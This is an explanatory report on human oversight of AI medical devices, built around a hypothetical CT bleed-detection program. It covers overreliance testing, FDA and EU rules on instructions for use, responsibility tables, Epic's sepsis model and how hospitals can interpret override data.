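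The low error rate makes the study expensive. A radiologist who reads 100 scans at six minutes each will spend ten hours and encounter only one bleed that the software missed. With 60 radiologists, each given a different missed bleed, the manufacturer would have 60 tests of whether a radiologist catches the error. If they caught 36, or 60%, the true share could plausibly be between 47% and 71%. That would be enough to show that they do better than the 38% break-even point calculated earlier, but it would take 600 hours of radiologists' time. A manufacturer will be tempted to plant more errors and use fewer radiologists. If it does, it should check whether they trust the software less towards the end of the session, as they might if they notice how often it is wrong.

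Besides overall accuracy, the results should include at least the share of wrong outputs that the radiologists followed and the share of right outputs that they rejected. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that some studies omit these figures and only measure whether people do better with AI than alone.

An invented example shows what this can miss. Suppose the old screen marks flagged scans with a small icon, and a new one displays "bleed found" or "no bleed found" in large letters. Two similar groups of radiologists each test one screen, with 1,000 decisions per group. Before they see the output, both groups do equally well.

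| | Before seeing the output | With the old screen | With the new screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 915 | 925 | 941 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 100 | – | 30 | 50 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 900 | – | 45 | 9 |
| Bleeds missed, of 100 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

With the new screen, the radiologists are more accurate overall, making 16 more correct decisions, mostly because they stop reporting bleeds on clear scans when the software detects none. But they also follow half of the software's wrong outputs, up from 30%, and miss more bleeds than they did before seeing any output. In a real study, the difference between six and nine missed bleeds could easily be chance, so the manufacturer would need many more than 100 bleeds to be sure the difference was real.

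The decisions recorded beforehand show how much of this the software caused. Suppose that on 15 of the 100 scans with a wrong output, the radiologists had already made the same mistake themselves. They then changed a right decision to a wrong one on 15 scans with the old screen and on 35 with the new one. Only these changes count as over-reliance in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which describes two summary measures, relative self-reliance and relative AI-reliance. They correspond to the two rates from Chanda's dermatology experiment:

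- Relative self-reliance (keeping a right decision when the output is wrong) falls from 70 of 85 (82%) with the old screen to 50 of 85 (59%) with the new one.
- Relative AI-reliance (correcting a wrong decision when the output is right) rises from 25 of 70 (36%) to 61 of 70 (87%).

These measures describe what people do, but the manufacturer also needs to know why they do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, uses a two-part definition of appropriate reliance: telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and acting on the difference. A radiologist who suspects that an output is wrong but follows it anyway does the first but not the second. Her confidence ratings and interview may reveal this, and she probably needs an easier way to disagree with the output more than she needs a clearer screen.

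The manufacturer should decide before the study what results would be good enough, and set a separate limit for missed bleeds. Otherwise it could choose to report the 941 after seeing the results in the table above.

### What the FDA receives and what the public can see

A hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a summative test of the software it is buying. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), which has applied since 1 August, sorts submissions into three categories, and the FDA expects summative test data only for the highest. Under the 2022 draft, a new device with critical tasks would have fallen into that category. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* explains that a manufacturer can now argue that the data are unnecessary, for example because the interface is simple and existing controls have worked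 well. Novel technology, a complex interface or recent recalls for use errors count in favour of sending the data.

The FDA's more specific advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft. It contains fairly detailed recommendations on human factors, according to Henry and Forton (2026) in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

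The public usually sees only a short summary of each submission to the FDA. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, screened 1,105 summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and kept the 519 that seemed relevant to their criteria for trustworthy AI. Only 136 of the 519 (26%) contained evidence on usability, or 12% of all the summaries screened. The researchers counted clinician feedback and fit with clinical workflow as well as usability tests, and much of the evidence concerned compliance with general standards such as IEC 62366. Among the 519, the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025.

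Evidence from clinicians using the device is even rarer in radiology. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed 717 devices authorised by June 2024. Manufacturers had tested 56 of them (8%) with a human operator and 33 (5%) prospectively, meaning on new cases as they arose. Some of the others may only process images, so the lack of testing with an operator is less worrying for them. It is more worrying for software that flags bleeds, because the effect on the patient depends on what the radiologist does next.

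Both reviews relied on public summaries, which may leave out tests that manufacturers did. But searches of trial registries and journals also turn up few tests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers all AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

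Problems with use may also matter after sale. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) covers 903 AI devices. Among the recalled devices, the most frequently reported problem was that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected, with 12 devices affected. Devices with such reports had about three times the estimated risk of recall, but there were so few recalls that the true figure could be anywhere from no increase to more than ten times.

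## Writing instructions for use that define responsibilities

The instructions for use are the manufacturer's main way to tell people how it expects them to use a device. For the CT software, they have to cover how the hospital sets it up, how the radiologist reads a scan with it and what the manufacturer will do itself. If the instructions mention monitoring the software's accuracy without saying who does it, the hospital and the manufacturer may each assume that the other is doing it.

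### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the AI Act lists what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain, and will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions to be concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. The table lists the required contents, with invented entries for the CT software.

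| Item in Article 13(3) | What the CT software's instructions might contain |
|---|---|
| (a) Who the manufacturer is | Name, address and a phone number that works at night |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Helps radiologists find bleeds on head scans of adults |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may change them | Flags 90 of 100 bleeds and 10 of 100 clear scans; less accurate if the patient moved |
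| (b)(iii) Circumstances that create risks, including foreseeable misuse | Emergency doctors may take a missing flag as an all-clear |
| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain the output | An arrow points to the suspected bleed but does not show its edge |
| (b)(v) Performance for particular groups | Separate results for patients over 80 |
| (b)(vi) Input data, and relevant facts about training and test data | Needs slices no thicker than 5 mm; tested on 4,000 scans from six hospitals |
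| (b)(vii) Help in interpreting the output | How often a flag is right, depending on how common bleeds are |
| (c) Changes planned in advance | Up to two updates a year, within stated limits on accuracy |
| (d) Human oversight measures | Marks stay hidden until the radiologist records her own reading |
| (e) Hardware, lifetime, maintenance and updates | Server requirements, five years of support, a monthly check with test scans |
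| (f) Logs | How to export each output with its time and software version |

Some of the information that a radiologist needs most is required only conditionally. The manufacturer must give performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and help with interpretation "where applicable". A manufacturer would struggle to argue that help with interpretation is not applicable to software that shows only a flag. The condition on group performance allows more discretion, and a manufacturer with poor results for one group has a motive to leave them out.

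The instructions must give the accuracy that the manufacturer found in testing, which is also the accuracy that "can be expected". A hospital can expect the CT software's 90% figures only if its patients and scanners resemble those in the test. Even then, the meaning of a flag depends on how common bleeds are. The instructions could let each hospital look up its own figures:

| Scans with a bleed | Flags that are right | Unflagged scans that contain a bleed |
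|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 440 |
| 5 in 100 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 170 |
| 10 in 100 | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 80 |
| 20 in 100 | About 7 in 10 | About 1 in 37 |

An overall figure can also hide a weakness that the manufacturer knows about. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 test scans contained a bleed and the software flagged 360 of those 400, which gives the advertised 90%. Forty of the bleeds were thin layers against the skull, and the software flagged only 24 of these, or 60%. It flagged 336 of the other 360, or 93%. A radiologist who knows this can look longer at the edge of the brain. Because there were only 40 thin bleeds, the true figure for them could plausibly be from 45% to 74%, and the instructions should give that range.

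A manufacturer has to describe the risks of any misuse it can foresee, even if its instructions prohibit that misuse. For example, the instructions may say that only radiologists may use the flags, but the manufacturer may foresee that an emergency doctor will take the absence of a flag as a reason to send a patient home. It then has to describe that risk, so that the hospital knows to keep the flags off the emergency department's screens if the manufacturer hasn't already done so.

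### What the MDR and the FDA add

Annex I of the MDR already requires instructions for use to state the device's intended purpose, patients and users, its performance, its remaining risks and any special training that users need. The instructions must also carry the date of the latest revision and tell users to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority. The manufacturer must write them in terms the intended user will readily understand. It may omit instructions for a class I or IIa device that people can use safely without them, but Article 13 of the AI Act has no such exception for high-risk AI.

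US law requires the labelling of a prescription device to give licensed practitioners enough information to use it safely and for its intended purpose. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends ways for manufacturers to meet this requirement.

| Subject | AI Act, Article 13 | MDR, Annex I | US draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Metrics, expected level and what may change it | Performance characteristics | Metrics with confidence intervals, and details of the validation study |
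| Groups of patients | Performance by group, when appropriate | Intended patient groups | Results by patient characteristics, site and equipment |
| Human role | Oversight measures | Intended users and special training | Degree of automation and how to use the output |
| Monitoring | How to collect and interpret logs, where relevant | Maintenance, and what to do if performance changes | Monitoring tools, if safe use depends on monitoring by the user |
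| Serious incidents | No specific item | Notice to report them | No specific item |

If a hospital can change the cut-off for a flag, the FDA recommends in the draft that the labelling explain when each setting is appropriate and how the person reading the output can tell which one is in use. A radiologist who works at two hospitals with different cut-offs needs to see the setting on the screen, because the flags look the same at both hospitals but are not equally likely to be right.

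The agency also wants labelling to include limitations that are not serious enough for a formal warning. For example, if the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the user should know this when the software suggests that form as the diagnosis. The instructions may also have to define terms that the hospital and the manufacturer use differently, because these can cause problems during installation. The hospital's records may use "sex" for sex at birth, while the manufacturer's data use it for what patients reported.

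A manufacturer that sells in both markets can write one set of instructions that meets the most demanding entry in each row. This would also prepare it for the Commission's pending reform. A strategist at the inspection company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the reform would in effect move the AI Act's requirements for medical devices into Annex I of the MDR. The manufacturer would then have to cite a different law, but might not have to rewrite much of the instructions.

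### Users and deployers under MDCG 2025-6

The AI Act's instructions are for deployers, while the MDR's are for users, meaning any health professional or lay person who uses a device. The AI Act does not define "user". MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the two laws fit together, cautions manufacturers against treating "deployer" and "user" as equivalent. The EU's AI Board and Medical Device Coordination Group endorsed it in June 2025.

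The hospital that runs the CT software is a deployer, and the radiologist it employs is a user. A doctor who buys the software for her own practice is both. A patient with the insulin app at home is only a user, so she depends on the instructions that device law requires. The FDA uses "user" more broadly, to include administrators who decide how to deploy a device.

The CT manufacturer needs to write a reference manual for the hospital, as deployer, and a page or two for the radiologist. If it wrote only for the deployer, it could produce a manual that the hospital's IT department understands but radiologists don't read. Having two documents also helps to reconcile "concise" with "complete".

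MDCG 2025-6 treats instructions as one part of a wider transparency duty. The manufacturer must also design the software so that deployers can interpret its output, and the assessment before sale must cover this. Instructions should also help deployers choose a suitable system, so hospitals need to receive them before signing the contract. Manufacturers have a separate duty, whatever the device's risk class, to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. According to Cooley, the 2026 amendment did not delay this duty for new systems, so it has applied to them since 2 August.

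Under the guidance on human oversight, manufacturers should build in limits that the system cannot override and let people intervene in critical decisions. A manufacturer can count oversight as a risk control, but safer design still takes priority over giving users information. In one example from the guidance, a highly autonomous surgical device should not let anyone interrupt a critical part of the operation if that would leave the patient at risk. The instructions for such a device would have to tell the surgeon when she cannot safely take over.

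The four-sentence answer on usability requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' knowledge and training, but it does not mention automation bias. The expectation that usability work will cover automation bias comes from reading this answer together with Article 14.

The guidance on accountability is mostly about documentation. Manufacturers have to describe how the software turns inputs into outputs, so that they and the deployers can explain decisions made with it. This documentation won't settle who should be held responsible for a missed bleed. The guidance on traceability is more practical and distinguishes tracing the product from tracing how it functioned. After a missed bleed, an investigator would need to know which version the hospital was running and what that version displayed for the scan.

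Under the guidance, manufacturers should train deployers where appropriate and advise on the education people need to understand the output. The guidance also relies on a general duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy. The 2026 amendment softened that duty, so that the Commission and member states now "support and facilitate" literacy instead. Cooley thinks organisations will need less evidence of compliance, although the substance of the duty remains. The CT manufacturer should therefore specify the training radiologists need before they use the software, rather than assume they already have it.

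None of this guidance is binding, and the date it gives for the high-risk duties is now a year too early. It also leaves a gap for software that a hospital builds for its own use. If the hospital meets the MDR's conditions for in-house devices, no notified body has to assess the software. The software is therefore not high-risk and Article 13 does not apply, although the hospital's radiologists still need the same information.

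### A responsibility table for the CT software

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to describe the oversight measures but does not prescribe a format. A table makes missing names and deadlines easy to spot. The ten-day limit below comes from the MDR. The other numbers are examples that the manufacturer would have to test and agree on with hospitals.

| Step | Who acts | What they need | By when | What they record |
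|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local set-up | The hospital's imaging lead runs the test, with the manufacturer's engineer | 1,000 past scans with confirmed diagnoses | Before any radiologist sees a flag | Bleeds missed, share of flags that are right, cut-off chosen |
| Reading | The radiologist | The whole scan, six minutes and hidden marks | Within an hour of the scan | Her finding before she sees the marks, and her final report |
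| Disagreement | The radiologist decides; if unsure, she asks a second radiologist | The marked area, any earlier scan and a colleague's phone number | Before she signs the report; the colleague answers within 30 minutes | Whether she accepted or dismissed the flag, and who helped |
| Device failure | The IT desk returns the worklist to order of arrival; the manufacturer repairs the software | An automatic alert and a printed procedure | Worklist within 10 minutes; repair within a day | Start and end times, and the scans affected |
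| Software update | The manufacturer sends a notice; the imaging lead repeats the local test and approves the update | New accuracy figures and revised instructions | Notice 30 days ahead; approval before the switch | Version, date, and test results before and after |
| Incident | The radiologist tells the imaging lead, who tells the manufacturer, which tells the authority | The scan, the output as displayed and the log | Same shift; next day; for a death, within ten days of the manufacturer learning of it | What the software showed, what she decided and what happened to the patient |

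The manufacturer should check that each row still works when the hospital has the fewest staff. At 3 a.m., the only radiologist on duty may have no colleague available within 30 minutes. The instructions then need a fallback, such as treating the patient as having a possible bleed until a second radiologist has looked at the scan. Alternatively, the hospital could arrange remote cover before it switches the software on.

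Of the tasks in the table, a hospital will be most tempted to skip local set-up, because the software appears to work without it. If the manufacturer considers the set-up test essential, it can keep the flags switched off until someone enters the results.

### Rewriting a weak clause

Many responsibility clauses are more like this one: "The physician must verify all results." The emergency doctor is a physician too, so both she and the radiologist could think the other is responsible. The clause also gives no standard to verify the result against, and nothing to do if verification is impossible. The manufacturer could replace it with this:

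> Before you open the software's marks, look through every slice of the scan and record whether you see a bleed. Look especially closely along the inside of the skull, where the software misses about 4 bleeds in 10. Then open the marks and compare each one with the same spot on the original images and on any earlier scan. If you are sure there is no bleed, dismiss the flag. If you are unsure, call the second radiologist. Do not change your finding just because the software shows no flag. If you cannot examine the whole scan, do not use the software's output to report it as clear; mark your report as incomplete and call the second radiologist.

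The new clause is much longer, but a radiologist can follow it, an observer can see whether she did, and the manufacturer can test it. If most participants in the summative test open the marks before they have looked through the scan, the clause has failed and the screen has to enforce the order.

For some outputs, such as a sepsis score, the doctor has nothing to compare the result with. In that case, the clause should name something she can check. The manufacturer could ask her to confirm that the blood pressure and laboratory results behind the score belong to this patient and are less than four hours old. It could also tell her to examine the patient before withholding treatment because of a low score. If it can't name a useful check, it shouldn't describe the doctor as verifying the result.

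### Duties that instructions cannot create

Instructions can't substitute for fixing a flaw in the device. If the CT software becomes unreliable when slices are thicker than 5 mm, it should check the thickness itself, as it does the patient's age, instead of leaving this to the radiologist. A manufacturer can't comply with Article 13 through the instructions alone, because the article also requires a sufficiently transparent design.

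Clinicians also may not have time to do everything the instructions require. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 scans in an eight-hour shift, at six minutes each. For every scan, the manufacturer's first draft of the instructions requires her to spend 20 seconds recording her own finding and a minute comparing the scan with an earlier one. For the 18% of scans that are flagged, she must also spend 40 seconds checking the marks. These steps add an average of about 87 seconds per scan, or nearly two hours for all 80. She could read only about 64 scans in her shift, and the other 16 would have to wait or go to someone else.

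If she compares only the flagged scans with earlier ones, as in the rewritten clause, the extra time falls to about 50 minutes, which the hospital still has to provide. The manufacturer should add up the time its instructions require and tell the hospital the total before it buys the software. A hospital that can't provide the time should use the software in another role, such as reordering the worklist, or not buy it.

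### Who reads the instructions, and what is missing from them

There seems to be little direct research on how often clinicians read the instructions for AI devices, but many probably do not read them in full because of the time it would take. At two minutes a page, a 60-page manual takes two hours. A radiologist who uses ten AI products with manuals of that length would need 20 hours, and more after each update.

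Even people who read a warning may not follow it, as with the glucose meter users who skipped the disinfectant. A manufacturer can gather better evidence for its own device by counting how many radiologists open the instructions without prompting during the summative test, and by using an electronic manual to record which pages people open after sale. If hardly anyone has opened the page on thin bleeds, the manufacturer knows it has to put the information somewhere else.

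Hospitals often have too little public information to judge an AI device before they buy it. Fehr and colleagues (2024) used 55 questions to score the public documentation for 14 AI radiology products sold in the EU. The median score was 29% and the highest was 61%. Much of the missing information was about training data and limits on deployment, which a hospital needs to judge whether a product suits its patients.

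These scores are based on public documents, and customers may receive fuller instructions. A hospital should ask for the full instructions while it is still comparing products, and treat a refusal as a reason to choose another product.

### Whom detailed duties protect

A sceptic could object that detailed duties mostly help the manufacturer's lawyers. The manufacturer writes the instructions and can add each duty at almost no expense to itself. After an injury, it can search the list for one that the radiologist skipped. If there are 40 duties per scan and an extremely conscientious radiologist performs each of them 99% of the time, independently of the others, she will complete all 40 on only 67% of scans. The manufacturer could point to a breach on the other third.

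A long list of duties can give the manufacturer a defence, as the objection says, but a vague clause gives it a better one. If the instructions require the radiologist to "verify all results", the manufacturer can call every missed bleed a breach, because a successful check would have found it. She has no way to show that she complied. Under the rewritten clause, she can use the log to show that she recorded her own finding before she opened the marks. If she also searched the whole scan and still missed the bleed, the hospital and the manufacturer have to consider whether the task was too hard or the software misled her.

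Specific instructions also place responsibility on the manufacturer. If it discloses that the software misses 4 in 10 thin bleeds, hospitals have a reason to ask why it hasn't fixed the problem. A radiologist is harder to blame when the manufacturer has stated that a scan needs six minutes and her hospital allowed her two, although the hospital may then have to answer for the lack of time.

So the detail is defensible if the list is short and people can do what is on it. The manufacturer should include a duty only if representative users performed it in testing, within the time they would have at work. It should also accept duties of its own, as it does in four of the six steps in the table for the CT software. If a manufacturer assigned every task to the hospital and the radiologist, the sceptic would have a good point.

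Disclaimers such as "for information only" are weaker still, since they don't give anyone a check to perform. They may also contradict the product's advertised purpose. A company that advertises software for finding bleeds can't disclaim that purpose in a line at the bottom of the screen, because the MDR's definition of intended purpose includes sales material. Whether a warning reduces what the company owes an injured patient is a separate question of liability law.

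### Instructions on the screen and after an update

The FDA's draft recommends building important information into the user interface, so that people have it when and where they need it. A radiologist may open the manual only once, but she sees the screen 80 times a shift. The CT software could display "Analysed, no flag. Misses 1 bleed in 10." beside an unflagged scan, and "Not analysed: slices too thick." beside a scan it could not process.

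The manufacturer should test the wording, because accurate figures can leave different impressions. At a hospital where 10% of scans show a bleed, the software misses 1 bleed in 10, and about 1 unflagged scan in 80 contains a bleed. The second figure is closer to what the radiologist needs for the scan in front of her, but it may sound so reassuring that she hurries. The manufacturer could also tell her to expect the software to miss about four bleeds in every five shifts of 80 scans. It should then compare how carefully radiologists search the scans when each version is on the screen.

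More messages may not help, since users may ignore them, as the clinical officers in Kenya did with many of their red alerts. The screen should show only information that could change how the radiologist handles the current scan, with a link to the rest.

Article 13 allows instructions in digital form, and EU device rules let manufacturers supply them through the software itself. Digital instructions are easy to update, but if the software fails, the page explaining what to do could become unavailable too. The hospital should keep that page on paper or on a separate system.

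Electronic instructions also have to match the software version each hospital is running. If the manufacturer updates the instructions on its website on Monday and a hospital installs the new software on Friday, the hospital's radiologists will have the wrong accuracy figures for four days. The manufacturer can avoid this by linking from the software to the instructions for the installed version.

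Updates can now reach hospitals without a new regulatory review. Under MDCG 2025-6, changes to a device that continues to learn after sale do not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified them and had them assessed before sale. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes a similar arrangement in the US. After such an update, the instructions for use may be the main way radiologists learn that the meaning of a flag has changed.

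Suppose the CT manufacturer's plan permits any update that flags at least 90 of 100 bleeds and no more than 180 of 900 clear scans. At a hospital with that mix of patients, the manufacturer can promise in the instructions that at least one flag in three will be right after every permitted update. But a radiologist used to a higher share still needs to know when it falls. A notice such as "New version since Monday: about 1 in 3 flags are right, down from 1 in 2" should stay on her screen for several shifts, because she may be away on the day of the update.

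The manufacturer should also keep every earlier version of the instructions and record when each hospital used it. If the manufacturer overwrites old versions, nobody investigating a missed bleed will be able to establish what the radiologist had been told.

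## Running oversight in a hospital or clinic

Even when a device's instructions are clear, the hospital decides who reads the scans, how long they have and whether anyone checks the logs. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 26* lists what the AI Act requires of deployers. These requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless the pending device reform changes this.

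In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. In the US, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies.

| Task, in order | AI Act, Article 26 | Other sources |
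|---|---|---|
| Check that patients, scanners and workflow match the intended purpose | Follow the instructions; ensure that input data the hospital controls are relevant and representative | DCB0160: identify hazards before use |
| Test on local data | Only if the instructions require it | Joint Commission and CHAI: seek validation that reflects local patients |
| Name the people who oversee the device | Choose people with competence, training and authority, and support them | DCB0160: a clinical safety officer; Joint Commission and CHAI: training for each role |
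| Decide how to handle disagreement | The hospital organises this around the manufacturer's oversight measures | DCB0160: put any resulting risk in the hazard log |
| Monitor and keep logs | Monitor as the instructions describe; keep logs for at least six months | Joint Commission and CHAI: monitor riskier tools more closely |
| Report incidents | Tell the manufacturer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | MDR: the manufacturer reports to the authority |
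| Suspend the device | Stop if following the instructions may create a risk, and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authority | DCB0160: review the safety case when something changes |

The AI Act includes a duty to tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them and a duty to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. These mostly don't apply to hospitals that use medical devices, because both duties cover a separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

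### Checking the fit and testing locally

The hospital can begin by comparing last month's scans with the CT software's instructions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans were of children and another 120 had slices thicker than the software accepts. The software would give no output for 15% of the scans. The imaging department controls this input data and can probably fix the slice thickness by changing the scanner settings. It should also check that only radiologists will see the software's flags.

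Adapting the software is riskier than adapting the scanner. Retraining the software on local scans outside the manufacturer's plan may count as a substantial modification. Under Article 25, the hospital would then take on the manufacturer's duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026.

The hospital next tests the software on past scans with confirmed diagnoses. How precisely a test on 1,000 scans measures sensitivity depends on how many of them contain a bleed. If 100 do and the software flags 90 of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. If only 20 do and it flags 18, the range is 70% to 97%. A hospital with so few bleeds should add older scans with bleeds to measure sensitivity, but leave them out when calculating how often a flag is right. A small clinic may have to pool its scans with those of other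 sites.

Testing on past scans misses some problems, so the hospital should also run the software for a few weeks with its output hidden. This shows whether scans reach the software, how long results take and how many flags a night shift would have to handle.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

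Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations, and published the results in 2021. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) restates the main results. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When set to alert at a score of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, it flagged about 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis, and missed another 44 patients with sepsis.

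*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the problem extended beyond Michigan, with Epic's prediction models less accurate in outside studies than in the company's own figures. TechTarget gives the pooled area under the curve for the sepsis model as 0.65.

One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders antibiotics, which raises the score and triggers an alert for a condition she already suspects. According to Dutta, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before treatment began.

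A hospital could have discovered most of this by briefly running the model without showing clinicians its scores. Michigan had about 120 hospitalisations a day, so nine days would have covered more than 1,000 of them, including about 66 with sepsis. If the model had caught 22 of the 66, its true sensitivity could plausibly have been between 23% and 45%, which is poor even at the upper end. The hospital would also have had to count the alerts per true case and ignore any alert that came after a doctor had acted. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally.

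Neither version of the model had FDA authorisation when hospitals adopted it, because Epic supplied it as decision support and not as a medical device. Hospitals therefore had no regulator's review to rely on. Under the FDA's current guidance, a sepsis alert that calls for action within hours would probably count as a device, because the task is time-critical.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced a fixed-weight regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible type of model that each health system can train on its own patients. It also adopted a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems, on 227,091 patient visits and stays. The table shows how it performed when they set the alert at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

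| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also warned of sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising it.

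Even so, a hospital can't rely on another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Michigan's 60% figure also overstates the model's performance, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of the hospital's sepsis cases, and the model can't score them reliably. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

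Better accuracy doesn't prove that patients do better. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study of the original model that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital, but they consider it prone to bias, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. Neither they nor Wong and colleagues measured the effect of version 2 on deaths. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

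### Alert volume and staffing

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals before deciding whether clinicians should see it. At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all patients. Averaged over the 168 days of the study, it flagged about 250 patients a day, about 220 of them wrongly.

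If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each of those patients, the checks would take about 42 hours a day, or five full shifts. If the hospitals could staff only two of those shifts, the nurses would have to skip or rush most of the checks, even though a human would officially still be reviewing every alert. The nurses would probably also learn to expect false alarms, because nearly nine in ten alerts would be false.

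The count of 250 includes each patient only once, but one patient can trigger many alerts because the model updates its score every 15 minutes. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours. When Wong and colleagues simulated this, there were far fewer alerts, but they were no more likely to be right.

Raising the cut-off helps more, but it also makes the model miss more cases. For patients admitted through the emergency department, about one alert in five was correct at the best-balanced cut-off, and the model missed 31% of the sepsis cases. The hospital should therefore first work out how many alerts its staff can check properly, then see how many cases the model would catch at that volume and decide whether the tool is still worth having.

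Someone has to be responsible for that decision. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody clearly holds duties such as testing, monitoring and correction. For the CT software, the hospital should name the imaging lead who reviews the logs, a deputy, and a person on every shift who may switch the software off without asking permission. It should also set aside time for this work in the rota, because a lead who is supposed to review logs between scans will probably stop within a few months.

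### When the clinician and the device disagree

Researchers on the UK's Shared CAIRE project staged mock consultations in which clinicians used an AI tool and actors played the patients. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* that both groups worried about what happens when the clinician and the tool disagree, and that everyone expected the clinician to be liable. Clinicians who expect to be blamed whether they follow the tool or override it may choose whatever looks easiest to defend. The hospital can reduce that pressure by deciding in advance what clinicians should do when they disagree with the tool.

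The two kinds of disagreement need different rules. If the radiologist sees a bleed that the software didn't flag, she should report it at once, because waiting for a second opinion could harm the patient. If she dismisses a flag, there is usually time for someone else to look.

Whether a second radiologist should look at every dismissed flag depends on how many missed bleeds this would find and how long it would take. Suppose the first radiologist correctly dismisses all 90 false flags in a month and wrongly dismisses two of the 90 true ones. Reading those 92 scans again at six minutes each would take about nine hours and could find the two missed bleeds. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile. At a hospital with few bleeds and just as many false flags, the same nine hours a month might find one missed bleed every few months.

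### Reading override data

The override rate, which is easy to get from the logs, can't show whether the human check works. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, install a new version of the CT software that the manufacturer says is wrong on about 20 of every 1,000 scans. In the first month, radiologists at each hospital override 20 of 1,000 outputs, and every override is correct. Each hospital's 2% override rate matches the manufacturer's stated error rate.

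| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Outputs followed | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong outputs among those followed | 2 | 49 |
| Total wrong outputs | 22 | 69 |

At North the software is accurate and the radiologists catch nearly all its errors. At South the software does much worse than promised, perhaps because of an older scanner, and the radiologists miss most of its errors. The logs contain only the first two rows, which are the same for both sites.

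To tell the hospitals apart, someone has to re-read a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed. If a share *e* of those reports is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* scans contains at least one error is roughly:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

At South, *e* is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%, so reviewing 59 scans gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But one error wouldn't be enough to tell South from North, since a sample of 59 at North would include one of its two errors about 12% of the time. A sample of 150 distinguishes them well, because it has about a 99% chance of including three or more errors at South, and North has only two in total. If the reviewer at South found eight errors in that sample, the hospital could estimate that about 5% of the agreed reports were wrong, with a plausible range of 3% to 10%.

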